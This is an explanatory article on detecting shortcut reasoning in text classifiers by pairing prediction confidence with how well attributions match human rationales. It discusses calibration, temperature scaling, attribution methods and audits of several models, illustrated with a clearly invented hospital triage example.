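# Using Confidence and Explanation Alignment to Flag Shortcut Reasoning in Text Classifiers

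## Why check confidence and evidence together

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels "a dull film with one good scene" as "negative", and a moderation classifier labels forum comments as "toxic" or "not toxic". Developers usually collect examples that people have already labelled and use a training procedure to adjust the program to match those labels, rather than writing the rule by hand. They then know how often the classifier is right, but they can't tell from that figure which words produced its answers.

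A classifier can rely on the wrong words. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when the data change. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research finding that sentiment classifiers largely ignore the text of a film review once it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Such a classifier scores well on reviews with ratings but has not learned much about opinions.

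The two-signal check examines each prediction for shortcuts. It compares the classifier's confidence with how well the words it relied on match the evidence people accept for that label. It flags the prediction when confidence is high and the match is poor.

### An invented triage note

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to sort incoming notes into "immediate" and "can wait". The hospital, the note and all the numbers that go with them are invented. The note has 20 words:

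> Rapid assessment form. Man, 58, brought in by daughter, unwell since breakfast. Pale, clammy, blood pressure 80/50. Takes aspirin daily.

The classifier marks it "immediate" and attaches the number 0.97. That number is its **confidence**, usually the probability that a classifier gives to the label it predicts. (Whether answers given at 0.97 are right 97% of the time is a matter of calibration, and needs its own test.)

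A nurse reads the same note, agrees with the label, and marks "pale", "clammy", "blood", "pressure" and "80/50" as her evidence. The words a person marks as evidence for a label are called a **rationale**. A rationale is one kind of reference evidence, which is whatever the checker compares the classifier's words with. Another kind would be a list of danger signs drawn up by a panel of doctors.

To find which words the classifier relied on, the hospital computes an **attribution**, a score for each word that estimates how much it contributed to the prediction. The three words of the header, "Rapid assessment form", account for 70% of the total, the nurse's five words for 15%, and the other twelve words for the remaining 15%. The header scores high because, when staff wrote the training notes, they used that form mostly for patients they had already judged to be in danger, so it usually appeared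 with the label "immediate".

**Explanation alignment** is how closely the words a model relied on match the reference evidence. Alignment is poor for this note. If the model had relied 15% on the header and 70% on the clinical words, alignment would have been good, but the answer and confidence could have been the same.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's **plausibility**, how convincing it is to people, from its **faithfulness**, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. If the classifier relied on the header "Rapid assessment form", highlighting "blood pressure 80/50" would look right to a nurse but be unfaithful, while highlighting the header would look absurd but be faithful. The paper also describes an imaginary explainer that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation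 whenever it is wrong. People who see these highlights will make better decisions because the more convincing ones accompany correct answers, but none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answers.

Alignment and plausibility are easy to confuse because researchers often measure them the same way. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that a common measure of plausibility is how closely a model's highlights resemble those that people marked. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, warn that such agreement does not establish whether the model relied on those words. Low overlap therefore reflects the classifier's behavior if the attribution is faithful, but otherwise it may reflect only the attribution method.

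### Why a held-out test misses the shortcut

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, a random part of the labelled examples that they don't use for training. This catches a classifier that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split puts the same misleading cue into both the training and held-out data.

Suppose the invented hospital holds out 1,000 notes, of which 200 are truly immediate. The header appears on 190 of those 200 and on 16 of the other 800. A rule that uses only the header would get 190 + 784 = 974 notes right, an accuracy of 97.4%. If the hospital then replaces the form and the header disappears, the same rule labels no notes immediate. It still gets 800 notes right, or 80%, but misses all 200 emergencies. The rule's held-out accuracy is the share of notes on which the header and the label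 agree, and the random split keeps this share about the same in training and testing.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment on pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network classified new pictures with the same layout very well. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, number of white pixels, and location), so testing on similar pictures can't show which one the network learned.

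Classifiers trained on real text can rely on shortcuts much like the triage header. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in an old collection of online discussions. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but their attribution method, LIME, showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The web post *LIME* reports a similar result for a second type of classifier, with 92.4% test accuracy, and notes that the pattern repeats in the test set.

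*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one news agency. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma removed the name, the topic fields and the duplicate articles, but a simple classifier's F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Differences in editorial style between the publishers were enough to keep the score high. A neural network, DistilBERT, scored even higher, at 0.9993. Verma then took three models trained on this collection and tested them on LIAR, a separate set of fact-checked claims. All three ranked true and false claims at close to chance, and none beat always guessing the more common label.

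Part of the collapse on LIAR probably comes from the change of genre, since LIAR consists of short claims and the training texts were whole articles. But the network also did worse than its near-perfect validation score suggested on a milder test, which used new topics from the same collection. Verma's explanation is that each article combines content that bears on its truth with a signature of its publisher. The signature predicts the label far better within the collection than it would outside it, and a training procedure that only minimises errors does nothing to favour the content.

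### From Clever Hans to a rule with thresholds

If test scores can't separate good rules from shortcuts, somebody has to look at what the classifier used. The problem is named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to count and do sums around 1900. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) recounts that Hans got the right answer about 90% of the time by picking up on the questioner's reactions.

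Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a counterpart to Clever Hans in an image classifier with excellent test accuracy. On many pictures of horses, heatmaps of the most relevant pixels highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the score from a neural network that relied on the horse and rider hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These interventions are the strongest part of the study because they don't depend on how someone interprets a heatmap.

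Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, though, and a year later Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, proposed a filter to do the first pass. They expected Clever Hans cases to combine high confidence with a "wrong" basis, and selected the pictures that met three conditions together:

confidence > θ₁, localisation < θ₂, faithfulness > θ₃

The θs are thresholds that the user picks. Localisation measures whether the most relevant pixel lies inside the outline that people drew around the object. To measure faithfulness, Li and colleagues restored a blurred picture piece by piece, most relevant pixels first, and measured how quickly the classifier's output rose. The filter turned up pictures in which the network recognised a "person" by the horse or motorbike, and a "tennis racket" by the court. They also found pictures of a motorbike with no rider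 that the network labelled "person", as one would expect from that shortcut. They offer a proposal with selected illustrations, and give no count of how many flagged pictures the network had classified using a shortcut or how many shortcuts the filter missed.

When a cue almost always agrees with the label, training tends to raise the probability the classifier assigns to that label, so shortcut reasoning can produce high confidence. In medical imaging, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) links reliance on shortcuts to overconfidence in a network's intermediate layers. The effect was much stronger when the validation data contained the same shortcut as the training data. Because this confidence was measured inside the network, the result is only indirect evidence about the single confidence score that a text classifier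 reports.

All of this work dealt mainly with images, though Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied Atari games. In a photograph, people can draw an outline around the horse. Text needs a substitute for that outline, and in the triage note it is the nurse's five words.

### The four combinations

Confidence and alignment both vary by degree, but once a user sets a threshold for each, every prediction falls into one of four groups.

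| Confidence | Alignment | What it suggests on a triage note | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | The classifier used the clinical signs. | That it used them properly. It might treat any blood pressure, even 120/80, as a sign of danger. |
| High | Poor | The classifier used a shortcut, such as the header. | That the answer is wrong, or that the header really was the basis. |
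| Low | Good | The classifier used the clinical signs and the case is borderline. | That the answer is wrong, or that other notes are free of shortcuts. |
| Low | Poor | The classifier found no clear basis, perhaps because the note is unusual or lacks clinical detail. | That no shortcut is at work. The header may be pulling one way and a normal blood pressure the other. |

The check flags only the second row. The two low-confidence rows matter less because a sensible hospital already sends uncertain notes to a nurse. A note with 0.97 confidence goes through without that review, so a second signal is most useful there.

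The triage note also shows how a flag differs from an error report. The classifier labeled the note correctly, so anyone looking for shortcuts among its mistakes would miss it, along with most of the other notes where the header happened to match the correct label.

### What has to be true for a flag to mean a shortcut

The step from "high confidence, poor alignment" to "this classifier used a shortcut" rests on three premises.

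1. The explanation is faithful. The header really did most of the work in producing "immediate".
2. The reference evidence is complete. Nothing outside the nurse's five words is a good reason for "immediate".
3. The cue will not hold on new data. Header and danger will come apart somewhere the hospital intends to use the classifier.

None of the three premises involves confidence. If all three hold, the classifier took a shortcut on this note whether its confidence was 0.97 or 0.60. High confidence is a reason to check this note first and a hint that some cue strongly determined the classifier's answer, but it cannot make up for a weak premise.

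Each premise can fail. Attribution methods disagree, sometimes wildly. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which one common method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others give it the lowest, and a fourth puts it in the middle. They can't all be faithful in the same sense. Li and colleagues concede that a poor match may come from the explainer rather than the model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that perfectly faithful explanations will ever exist, and want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

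Missing evidence in a human rationale is harder to notice. DeYoung and colleagues point out that a rationale should be sufficient to support the label but may omit other evidence that would support it just as well, and they had to collect fuller annotations for several of their datasets. The triage nurse marked only five words because those were enough. A cardiologist might have added the man's age and his daily aspirin, and a classifier that relied on those would score badly against the nurse's list even though they are valid evidence. Matching human evidence is also not always the right goal. Geirhos and colleagues observe that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human performance, and a classifier that did so might well use words that no nurse would mark.

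The remaining premise is a forecast, which can't be derived from the attribution or the rationale. If the hospital keeps the form and continues to reserve it for the sickest patients, the header will still predict danger. The header also carries real information, because it reflects the judgement of whoever chose the form. The hospital might still reasonably object that it wanted an independent assessment and the classifier is repeating that person's judgement. That objection concerns the classifier's purpose, so it holds even if accuracy never drops.

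These doubts compound. If a team gives each of the three premises a 90% chance of holding on a given note and treats them as independent, all three hold with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. At 80% each, the probability is about 51%. If a premise fails, the flag alone doesn't show that the classifier is using a shortcut, though it may still be using one that the explanation or rationale has misdescribed.

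## Choosing and testing a confidence score

The confidence score that a classifier returns for the two-signal check depends on how its developers compute it, so 0.9 from one classifier can describe the same prediction as 0.7 from another. Whatever the formula, a team also has to test the score's calibration, meaning how closely it matches the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that relies entirely on a shortcut can still pass this test.

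### Three ways to turn probabilities into one score

A classifier with K labels usually gives each label a probability, and the K probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a triage classifier with three labels gives "immediate" 0.896, "urgent" 0.061 and "non-urgent" 0.043.

The **top-label probability** is the largest of these, 0.896. It is the easiest score to interpret, because among many answers given at 0.896, about 90% should be right.

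The **margin** is the largest probability minus the second largest, here 0.896 − 0.061 = 0.835. The smaller the margin, the closer the classifier was to choosing the second-ranked class.

**Normalised entropy** takes all the labels into account. Entropy, written H, measures how widely the probabilities spread:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

It is 0 when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when every label has the same share. Dividing by ln K therefore gives a number between 0 and 1. High entropy means doubt, so developers who want a confidence score subtract the result from 1:

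confidence = 1 − H / ln K

For the triage prediction, H is 0.098 + 0.171 + 0.135 = 0.404 and ln 3 is 1.099. The normalised entropy is therefore 0.404 / 1.099 = 0.368, and the confidence is 1 − 0.368 = 0.632.

| Probabilities | Top-label probability | Margin | 1 − H / ln K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.896, 0.061, 0.043 | 0.896 | 0.835 | 0.632 |
| 0.97, 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.66, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
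| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The second row is the invented note about the pale, clammy man, which the two-label classifier marked "immediate" at 0.97. A team that checks only notes scoring above 0.9 would examine this one if it used the top-label probability or the margin, but not if it used the entropy score. With two labels, all three scores rise and fall together, so they differ only in which notes pass a given threshold, and the team can correct for that by moving the threshold.

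With three or more labels, the scores can also disagree about which prediction is more confident. In the last two rows, the top-label probability and the margin rank 0.66, 0.17, 0.17 as more confident, while the entropy score ranks 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 higher because one of its labels has a probability near zero. Changing the threshold cannot resolve this disagreement, because it does not change how each score ranks the predictions.

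### What "confidence" means in a decision model's reply

The choice of formula has become a practical problem with a new kind of classifier, the single-pass decision model. TypeSafe AI released one, Jev, in September 2026, and several other developers released similar models within weeks. The user supplies a text and a question with fixed options, and the model returns a probability for each option, usually with a separate field labelled "confidence", but no explanation.

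Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited five openly available models of this kind, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The main test used 300 items from each of three sources. In e-SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. HANS is a similar task with sentence pairs on which a common shortcut fails. The third source was a set of emergency notes that Delaunay generated from templates. The audit also covered 250 prompts, half of them attacks on a chatbot, and 86 notes with planted trigger words. Delaunay asked the models each question separately, and repeated the tests after adding typing errors, adding irrelevant sentences, or removing all capitals and punctuation.

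Documentation for one of the models described the confidence field as showing "how concentrated the probabilities are". Delaunay found the exact formula. On 600 predictions from the four smaller models, 1 − H / ln K reproduced the returned number to within the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. The largest model, Clef-27B, used another formula:

confidence = (top-label probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

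This formula scores an even split as 0 and certainty as 1, and it would change the triage example's score from 0.896 to 0.844. Both formulas measure how concentrated the probabilities are, not how often the model is right, so a hospital would be wrong to read a score of 0.632 as a 63% chance that the label is correct.

A second audit, *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), prints two replies from Laya, a model Delaunay did not test. For a question with three options, Laya gave a top-label probability of 0.829 and a confidence of 0.516, which matches the entropy formula. For a yes-or-no question, the probability and the confidence were both 0.7214. The confidence field therefore holds different quantities in the two replies, and a threshold of 0.7 would accept the second answer and reject the first.

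The returned confidence field was also slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Delaunay measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, the top-label probability had an AUROC of 0.843 on e-SNLI, against 0.839 for the confidence field. On HANS the gap was wider, at 0.677 against 0.589. Part of the HANS gap may arise because HANS has only two labels, so Delaunay added two of the model's three probabilities, while the confidence field still reflected all three. Even so, the top-label probability is the better default for the two-signal check, since a team can compare it directly with accuracy.

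The confidence score also depends on how the user asks the question. When Delaunay put two questions about the same text into one request, Tev1-0.8B changed its yes-or-no answer on 11.7% of the 900 texts. The effect nearly disappeared when the added question was irrelevant ("Is the text written in English?"), so the cause was the content of the added question more than the length of the request. Tev1-4B, a larger model from the same developer, hardly changed its answers. If a team tests confidence on single questions but combines questions in production, its tests don't cover the scores it uses.

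### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a tester sorts labelled predictions into groups of similar confidence, such as 0.90 to 0.95 and 0.95 to 1.00. For each group the tester takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

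Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total.

The measure can miss a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, as an example using the invented hospital's 1,000 held-out notes shows. Suppose a classifier uses only the header "Rapid assessment form" and has learned fairly well how reliably the header predicts the label. It answers "immediate" with 0.92 confidence when the header is present and "can wait" with 0.99 confidence when it is absent.

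| Notes | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old form, header present | 206 | 0.92 | 0.922 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Old form, header absent | 794 | 0.99 | 0.987 | 0.003 | 0.0021 |
| New form, header always absent | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.190 | 0.1900 |

On the old form, the ECE is 0.0005 + 0.0021, or about 0.003, which is excellent even though the classifier ignores clinical signs. Its confidence matches how often the header indicates the correct label, which it usually does. The ECE rises to 0.19 after the hospital changes the form, but by then the classifier is missing all 200 emergencies.

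ECE has smaller weaknesses too. Its result depends on how the tester groups the predictions. If the hospital used one group from 0.9 to 1.0, the slight underconfidence in the first row would partly cancel the slight overconfidence in the second. ECE also doesn't distinguish confidence that is too high from confidence that is too low. In Delaunay's audit, Clef-27B labelled all 150 of its triage notes correctly and still had an ECE of 0.091, because its confidence was too low.

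Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious problem with ECE in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*. When a classifier is very accurate, its right answers dominate the average and can hide extreme confidence on its errors. They found that fine-tuned language models sometimes had better ECE than logistic regression, a simple method known for good calibration. The language models did much worse on the paper's alternative, the Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of right and wrong answers within each confidence group.

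The header classifier shows this pattern. On the old form, it makes 26 errors, with an average confidence of about 0.95. By the usual definition, though, this is not a calibration error, because a well-calibrated classifier that answers 794 notes with 0.99 confidence should get about eight of them wrong. A balanced score measures how confident the classifier is when it is wrong, rather than how accurate its probabilities are. That measure may well be more useful to a team looking for shortcuts.

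### Calibration when the shortcut stops working

The hospital's new form is invented, but HANS has a similar effect on real models. Its pairs can lead a classifier to treat a sentence as implying anything made of its words. "The nurse who called the porter left" contains "the porter left", but it was the nurse who left. This shortcut gives the right answer on half of Delaunay's 300 pairs.

| Tev1-0.8B on | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
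|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.037 |
| HANS | 0.663 | 0.876 | 0.213 |
| Emergency notes | 0.637 | 0.783 | 0.151 |

The smallest model looks trustworthy on e-SNLI, but on HANS its accuracy falls by 20 points while its average confidence rises slightly, from 0.848 to 0.876. The rise means little, because adding two of the three probabilities together pushes confidence up somewhat. Average confidence on HANS exceeds accuracy by 0.213, the same as the ECE, which happens when a model is overconfident in practically every group. The model's errors were concentrated on pairs in which the second sentence appears as an unbroken string inside the first, as in the nurse example.

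The four larger models did far better on HANS, with accuracies from 0.893 to 0.940 and ECEs from 0.030 to 0.087. Size probably explains much of this, since Tev1-4B comes from the same developer as Tev1-0.8B and scored 0.933. But the models also differ in their training, and Delaunay warns against crediting size alone.

Calibration also depends on how the score is obtained. Delaunay tested two methods with Gemma4-8B, a general-purpose language model. On HANS, reading the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers gave an ECE of 0.144, while asking the model to write its probabilities as text gave 0.378. On e-SNLI, the written probabilities were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.045 against 0.286. A team therefore can't assume that a calibration result for one method or task holds for another.

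The HANS result supports the idea behind the two-signal check because it shows a model remaining confident on texts where a shortcut misleads it. However, Delaunay inferred the shortcut from the pattern of errors, and the ECE revealed the problem only because HANS already provided labeled pairs designed to break this particular rule.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it computes a raw score z for each label. It then converts the scores with this formula, in which T is normally 1:

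p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

To improve calibration, a developer chooses the temperature, T, that makes the correct labels in a set of held-out data as probable as possible. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 does the opposite. Someone who has only the probabilities can still apply the temperature by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total. With T = 2, the prediction 0.896, 0.061, 0.043 becomes 0.676, 0.176, 0.148.

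"Immediate" still has the highest score, because dividing every raw score by the same positive number can't change their order. The classifier therefore gives every text the same label as before. On HANS, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Tev1-0.8B from 0.213 to 0.042, but the model still got a third of the pairs wrong.

That improvement also required labelled HANS pairs, because Delaunay repeatedly fitted the temperature on four-fifths of the data and applied it to the rest. A developer who had only e-SNLI would have found little to correct, and the resulting temperature would probably have left most of the overconfidence on HANS in place. The hospital's classifier is also already calibrated on the old form, so the best temperature there is close to 1 and barely changes the confidence. On the new form, a temperature of 3.3 would reduce the confidence from 0.99 to 0.80, which matches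 the accuracy. The ECE would then be zero, but the classifier would still label all 200 emergencies "can wait".

Rescaling can hide a shortcut from the two-signal check. If the check covers only notes scored above 0.9, it skips the hospital's 1,000 notes at 0.80, even though the classifier still uses the same rule. A team should therefore set its confidence threshold after rescaling and revisit it whenever the temperature changes.

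Temperature scaling can't correct some errors of confidence. On the 250 prompts in Delaunay's audit, Tev1-0.8B usually ranked attacks above harmless prompts (AUROC 0.933), but it gave most attacks a probability below 0.5, so it caught only 9.6% of them at the usual cut-off. With two labels, changing the temperature can't move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. The developer would have to lower the cut-off or use a method such as Platt scaling, which can shift the probabilities up or down as well as stretch them.

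### The Reliability Paradox

The header classifier shows that a classifier can be well calibrated and still rely on a shortcut. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) examined whether this happens in real classifiers. Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned each of five pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and BART) on eight datasets. These covered film reviews (SST-2), grammaticality (COLA), question types (TREC), news topics (AG News), and tweets labelled for emotion, hate, irony or sentiment.

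To find shortcuts, they combined two lists of words for each prediction. The first list came from the model. They used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to pick the three words that contributed most. The second came from the data. For every word w and label y they computed the local mutual information, or LMI:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The first factor is how often the word and the label occur together. The second is positive when the label is more common among texts with the word than among texts in general. A word scores high if it is both frequent and tied to the label. Bihani and Rayz listed the top 5% of words for each label. They counted a prediction as shortcut-cued when its most important words overlapped with the list for the predicted label.

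In the hospital's data, counting notes for simplicity, the header word "Rapid" occurs with the label "immediate" in 190 of 1,000 notes. Its LMI is 0.19 × ln(0.922 / 0.2) = 0.29. Suppose "clammy" occurs in 40 immediate notes and no others. It is a more reliable sign of danger than "Rapid", but because it is rarer, its LMI is only 0.04 × ln(1 / 0.2) = 0.06. Both words could easily rank in the top 5%, and the formula does not distinguish words in the form's header from symptoms.

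| Dataset | Shortcut-cued predictions, range over five models | ECE, range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.1–97.2% | 0.01 |
| Hate | 91.6–95.4% | 0.36–0.48 |
| SST-2 | 83.8–88.9% | 0.44–0.47 |
| COLA | 51.3–66.7% | 0.11–0.22 |

BERT had an ECE of 0.01 on AG News, even though 97.2% of its predictions were shortcut-cued. Bihani and Rayz conclude that a low ECE does not make a model's decision rules reliable. They also compare DeBERTa on AG News and TREC, where its F1 was about 0.95 and 0.94 and its ECE was 0.01 and 0.03. Despite these similar scores, DeBERTa was underconfident in many cases on TREC and relied more on function words and punctuation there, while it relied on content words on AG News.

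Bihani and Rayz also claim that better calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but the figures don't support this. The Hate dataset has almost as many shortcut-cued predictions as AG News and one of the worst ECEs, while COLA has the fewest such predictions and an ECE in between. The claim also fails when models are compared. Bihani and Rayz place RoBERTa among the better calibrated models that use more shortcuts, and DeBERTa among those that use fewer. But a plain average over the eight datasets gives 80% shortcut-cued predictions for RoBERTa and 83% for DeBERTa. The evidence fits the weaker claim that ECE, whether high or low, indicates little about shortcut use.

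### What the study counted as a shortcut

The 97.2% also needs careful interpretation, because it combines reliance on content words with reliance on function words and punctuation. Bihani and Rayz illustrate shortcuts with the sentence "This is awesome!", labelled positive, and count both "awesome" and the exclamation mark. They acknowledge that "awesome" has a much more consistent link to positive sentiment than the exclamation mark does, and they also report the two kinds of reliance separately. But a careful human reader who judged reviews by words like "awesome" and "tragic" would also have a high share of shortcut-cued predictions.

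News topics raise the same difficulty. "President" and "Minister" are fair evidence that an article belongs under world news, though they can mislead. The model filed one world news article, about relations between the United States and "oil-rich Venezuela", under business. Such errors show that a model sometimes gives a word too much weight, but a rule is a shortcut only if it fails on new data, and the errors don't show that 97% of the model's answers would. Bihani and Rayz did not test their models on changed data. They also treat 50% as chance level without showing that three randomly chosen words would overlap with the list half the time.

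The ECE figures for SST-2 have a separate problem. Bihani and Rayz published the ratio of F1 to the share of shortcut-cued predictions. For BERT on SST-2, the ratio is 1.03 and the share is 88.88%, and multiplying the two gives an F1 of about 0.915. Accuracy should be close to that because SST-2 has two labels in roughly equal numbers.

With two labels, the top-label probability is at least 0.5. If BERT had given every sentence that minimum confidence, the gap between its accuracy and confidence would have been 0.915 − 0.5 = 0.415, but the study reports an ECE of 0.44. The other four models exceed their limits in the same way. A higher value is possible only if a model gave its lowest confidence to right answers and its highest to wrong ones, which is hard to believe of five accurate models.

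The calculation may have used the probability of "positive" as the confidence for every sentence, including those the model labelled negative. A correct "negative" with a 0.03 probability of "positive" would then count as a correct answer with 0.03 confidence, a gap of nearly 1 between confidence and accuracy. About half the sentences are negative, so the ECE would be near 0.5. This explanation fits the figures, but nothing in the study confirms it. If it is right, the ECEs for COLA, Hate and Irony are also unreliable, because those datasets have two labels as well. The same doubt does not apply to AG News, the study's central example, which has four labels and an ECE of 0.01.

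### Unlearned language models

Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, extended this work to machine unlearning, in which developers try to remove the influence of certain training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. They trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU, a collection of questions about fictitious authors, whom the model could know about only from this training. They then applied four unlearning methods to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. They tested it with multiple-choice questions and counted an answer as shortcut-cued if at least one of its ten most important words was in the top 5% by LMI.

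The clearest case is a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to forget 10% of the data. The figures below are for questions about authors it should have remembered.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Shortcut-cued answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on TOFU | 0.266 | 0.516 | 80.0% |
| Trained on all the authors | 0.694 | 0.039 | 85.0% |
| After unlearning with DPO | 0.483 | 0.052 | 92.5% |

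Unlearning lowered the model's accuracy by 21 points but barely affected its calibration, and the share of shortcut-cued answers rose. In one correct answer about how an author's family influenced his writing, the important words included "does" and "about". These are better candidates for a shortcut than "awesome", since neither has anything to do with the author.

The first row weakens the argument, though. Before training on TOFU, the model could not have learned any cues specific to that dataset, and it was close to guessing among four options. Yet 80% of its answers already counted as shortcut-cued. Most of the measure therefore reflects how easily ten words overlap with a long list, and only changes from that level mean much. Shukla and Modi themselves recommend using the measure only for comparison. The changes are also small. All the published shares are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests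 that each is based on 40 questions, in which case the rise from 85% to 92.5% is three more answers.

Calibration sometimes worsened, too. Unlearning 10% of the data with the other three methods left the model with ECEs between 0.10 and 0.21. With only 1% unlearned, calibration stayed good and the share of shortcut-cued answers hardly changed. Shukla and Modi tested one model on one dataset and did not check whether the suspected shortcuts failed on new data. Their study adds an example of good calibration alongside suspected shortcut words, but it is weak evidence that unlearning causes shortcuts.

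### Confident answers that follow a stereotype

Even if ECE over a whole dataset is a poor indicator of shortcuts, the confidence of a single answer might still help. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this for one kind of bad rule, reliance on demographic stereotypes. They ran twelve models, most of them decision models or the language models underlying them, on three bias benchmarks and collected 1,638,000 decisions. The largest benchmark, BBQ, includes questions that the text does not answer. One passage says only that a neighbourhood has a rich part and a poor part, and the question is which group uses drugs. The correct choice is "Can't answer", but Clef-flash chose "poor people" with a probability of 0.95.

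Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked each BBQ question twice, with two of the options swapped the second time, and recorded whether the chosen answer changed. In 79 of 82 comparisons, a model's average confidence was lower on the items where its answer changed than on those where it did not. In a separate test, they reran the questions in a different random sequence, and none of the 454,372 decisions with a confidence of at least 0.7 changed.

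Confidence was a poor guide to bias. For the two Clef models, answers with confidence above 0.7 were more stereotyped than answers with confidence below 0.5 in 20 of 22 comparisons. Jev showed the opposite pattern in all 11 comparisons, and Laya's comparisons split six to five. A user who didn't already know how a model behaved could not tell from its confidence whether an answer followed a stereotype.

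Some of this variety may come from different definitions of confidence. Mozo Quesada and colleagues used the returned field for some models and computed probabilities for others, so they call the comparisons between models qualitative. With three options, a cut-off of 0.7 requires a top-label probability of about 0.9 under the entropy score, but only 0.8 under the formula that Delaunay found in Clef-27B. But differences in formula can't explain why, within each Clef model, the more confident answers were usually the more biased ones.

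Confidence did track accuracy when the text contained the answer. On those questions, the models were right 48.7% of the time at confidences below 0.5 and 96.6% of the time at 0.9 or above. Having people review only the low-confidence answers, though reasonable given these figures, would miss the most stereotyped answers from the Clef models, which had the largest bias scores in the audit.

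## Finding which words the model relied on

Whether the check flags a prediction can depend on the attribution method. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) includes a film review that complains about an "idiot sidekick" who looks slightly like Al Pacino. One method gave its highest score to "ino", a fragment of "Pacino", while LIME gave its highest score to "idiot". Comparing these results with a human rationale would flag a possible shortcut under the first method but not under LIME.

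### How the methods assign scores

The simplest method deletes one word, runs the classifier again, and records how far the probability of the original label falls:

score of word i = p(full text) − p(text without word i)

If removing "clammy" lowers the probability of the label "immediate" from 0.97 to 0.90, "clammy" scores 0.07. Scoring every word in a text of M words takes M + 1 runs of the classifier, one on the full text and one with each word removed.

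LIME removes many words at once. It makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the text, each missing a random set of words, and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

p ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b_M z_M

Here z_i is 1 if a copy keeps word i and 0 if it doesn't, and b_i is the word's score. Copies that keep more of the original text get more weight in the fit.

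Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a text classifier, adding words one at a time to an empty text changes the probability at each step. A word's Shapley value is the change in probability from adding that word, averaged over all possible orders of the words. The values add up to the difference between the probability for the full text and the probability for the empty one.

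An exact calculation needs the classifier's answer for every subset of the words, so most people use an estimate called KernelSHAP. It fits the same kind of formula as LIME but gives a copy that keeps k of the M words this weight:

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. Copies with nearly all the words or very few of them get the most weight, and this weighting makes the fitted scores approach the Shapley values.

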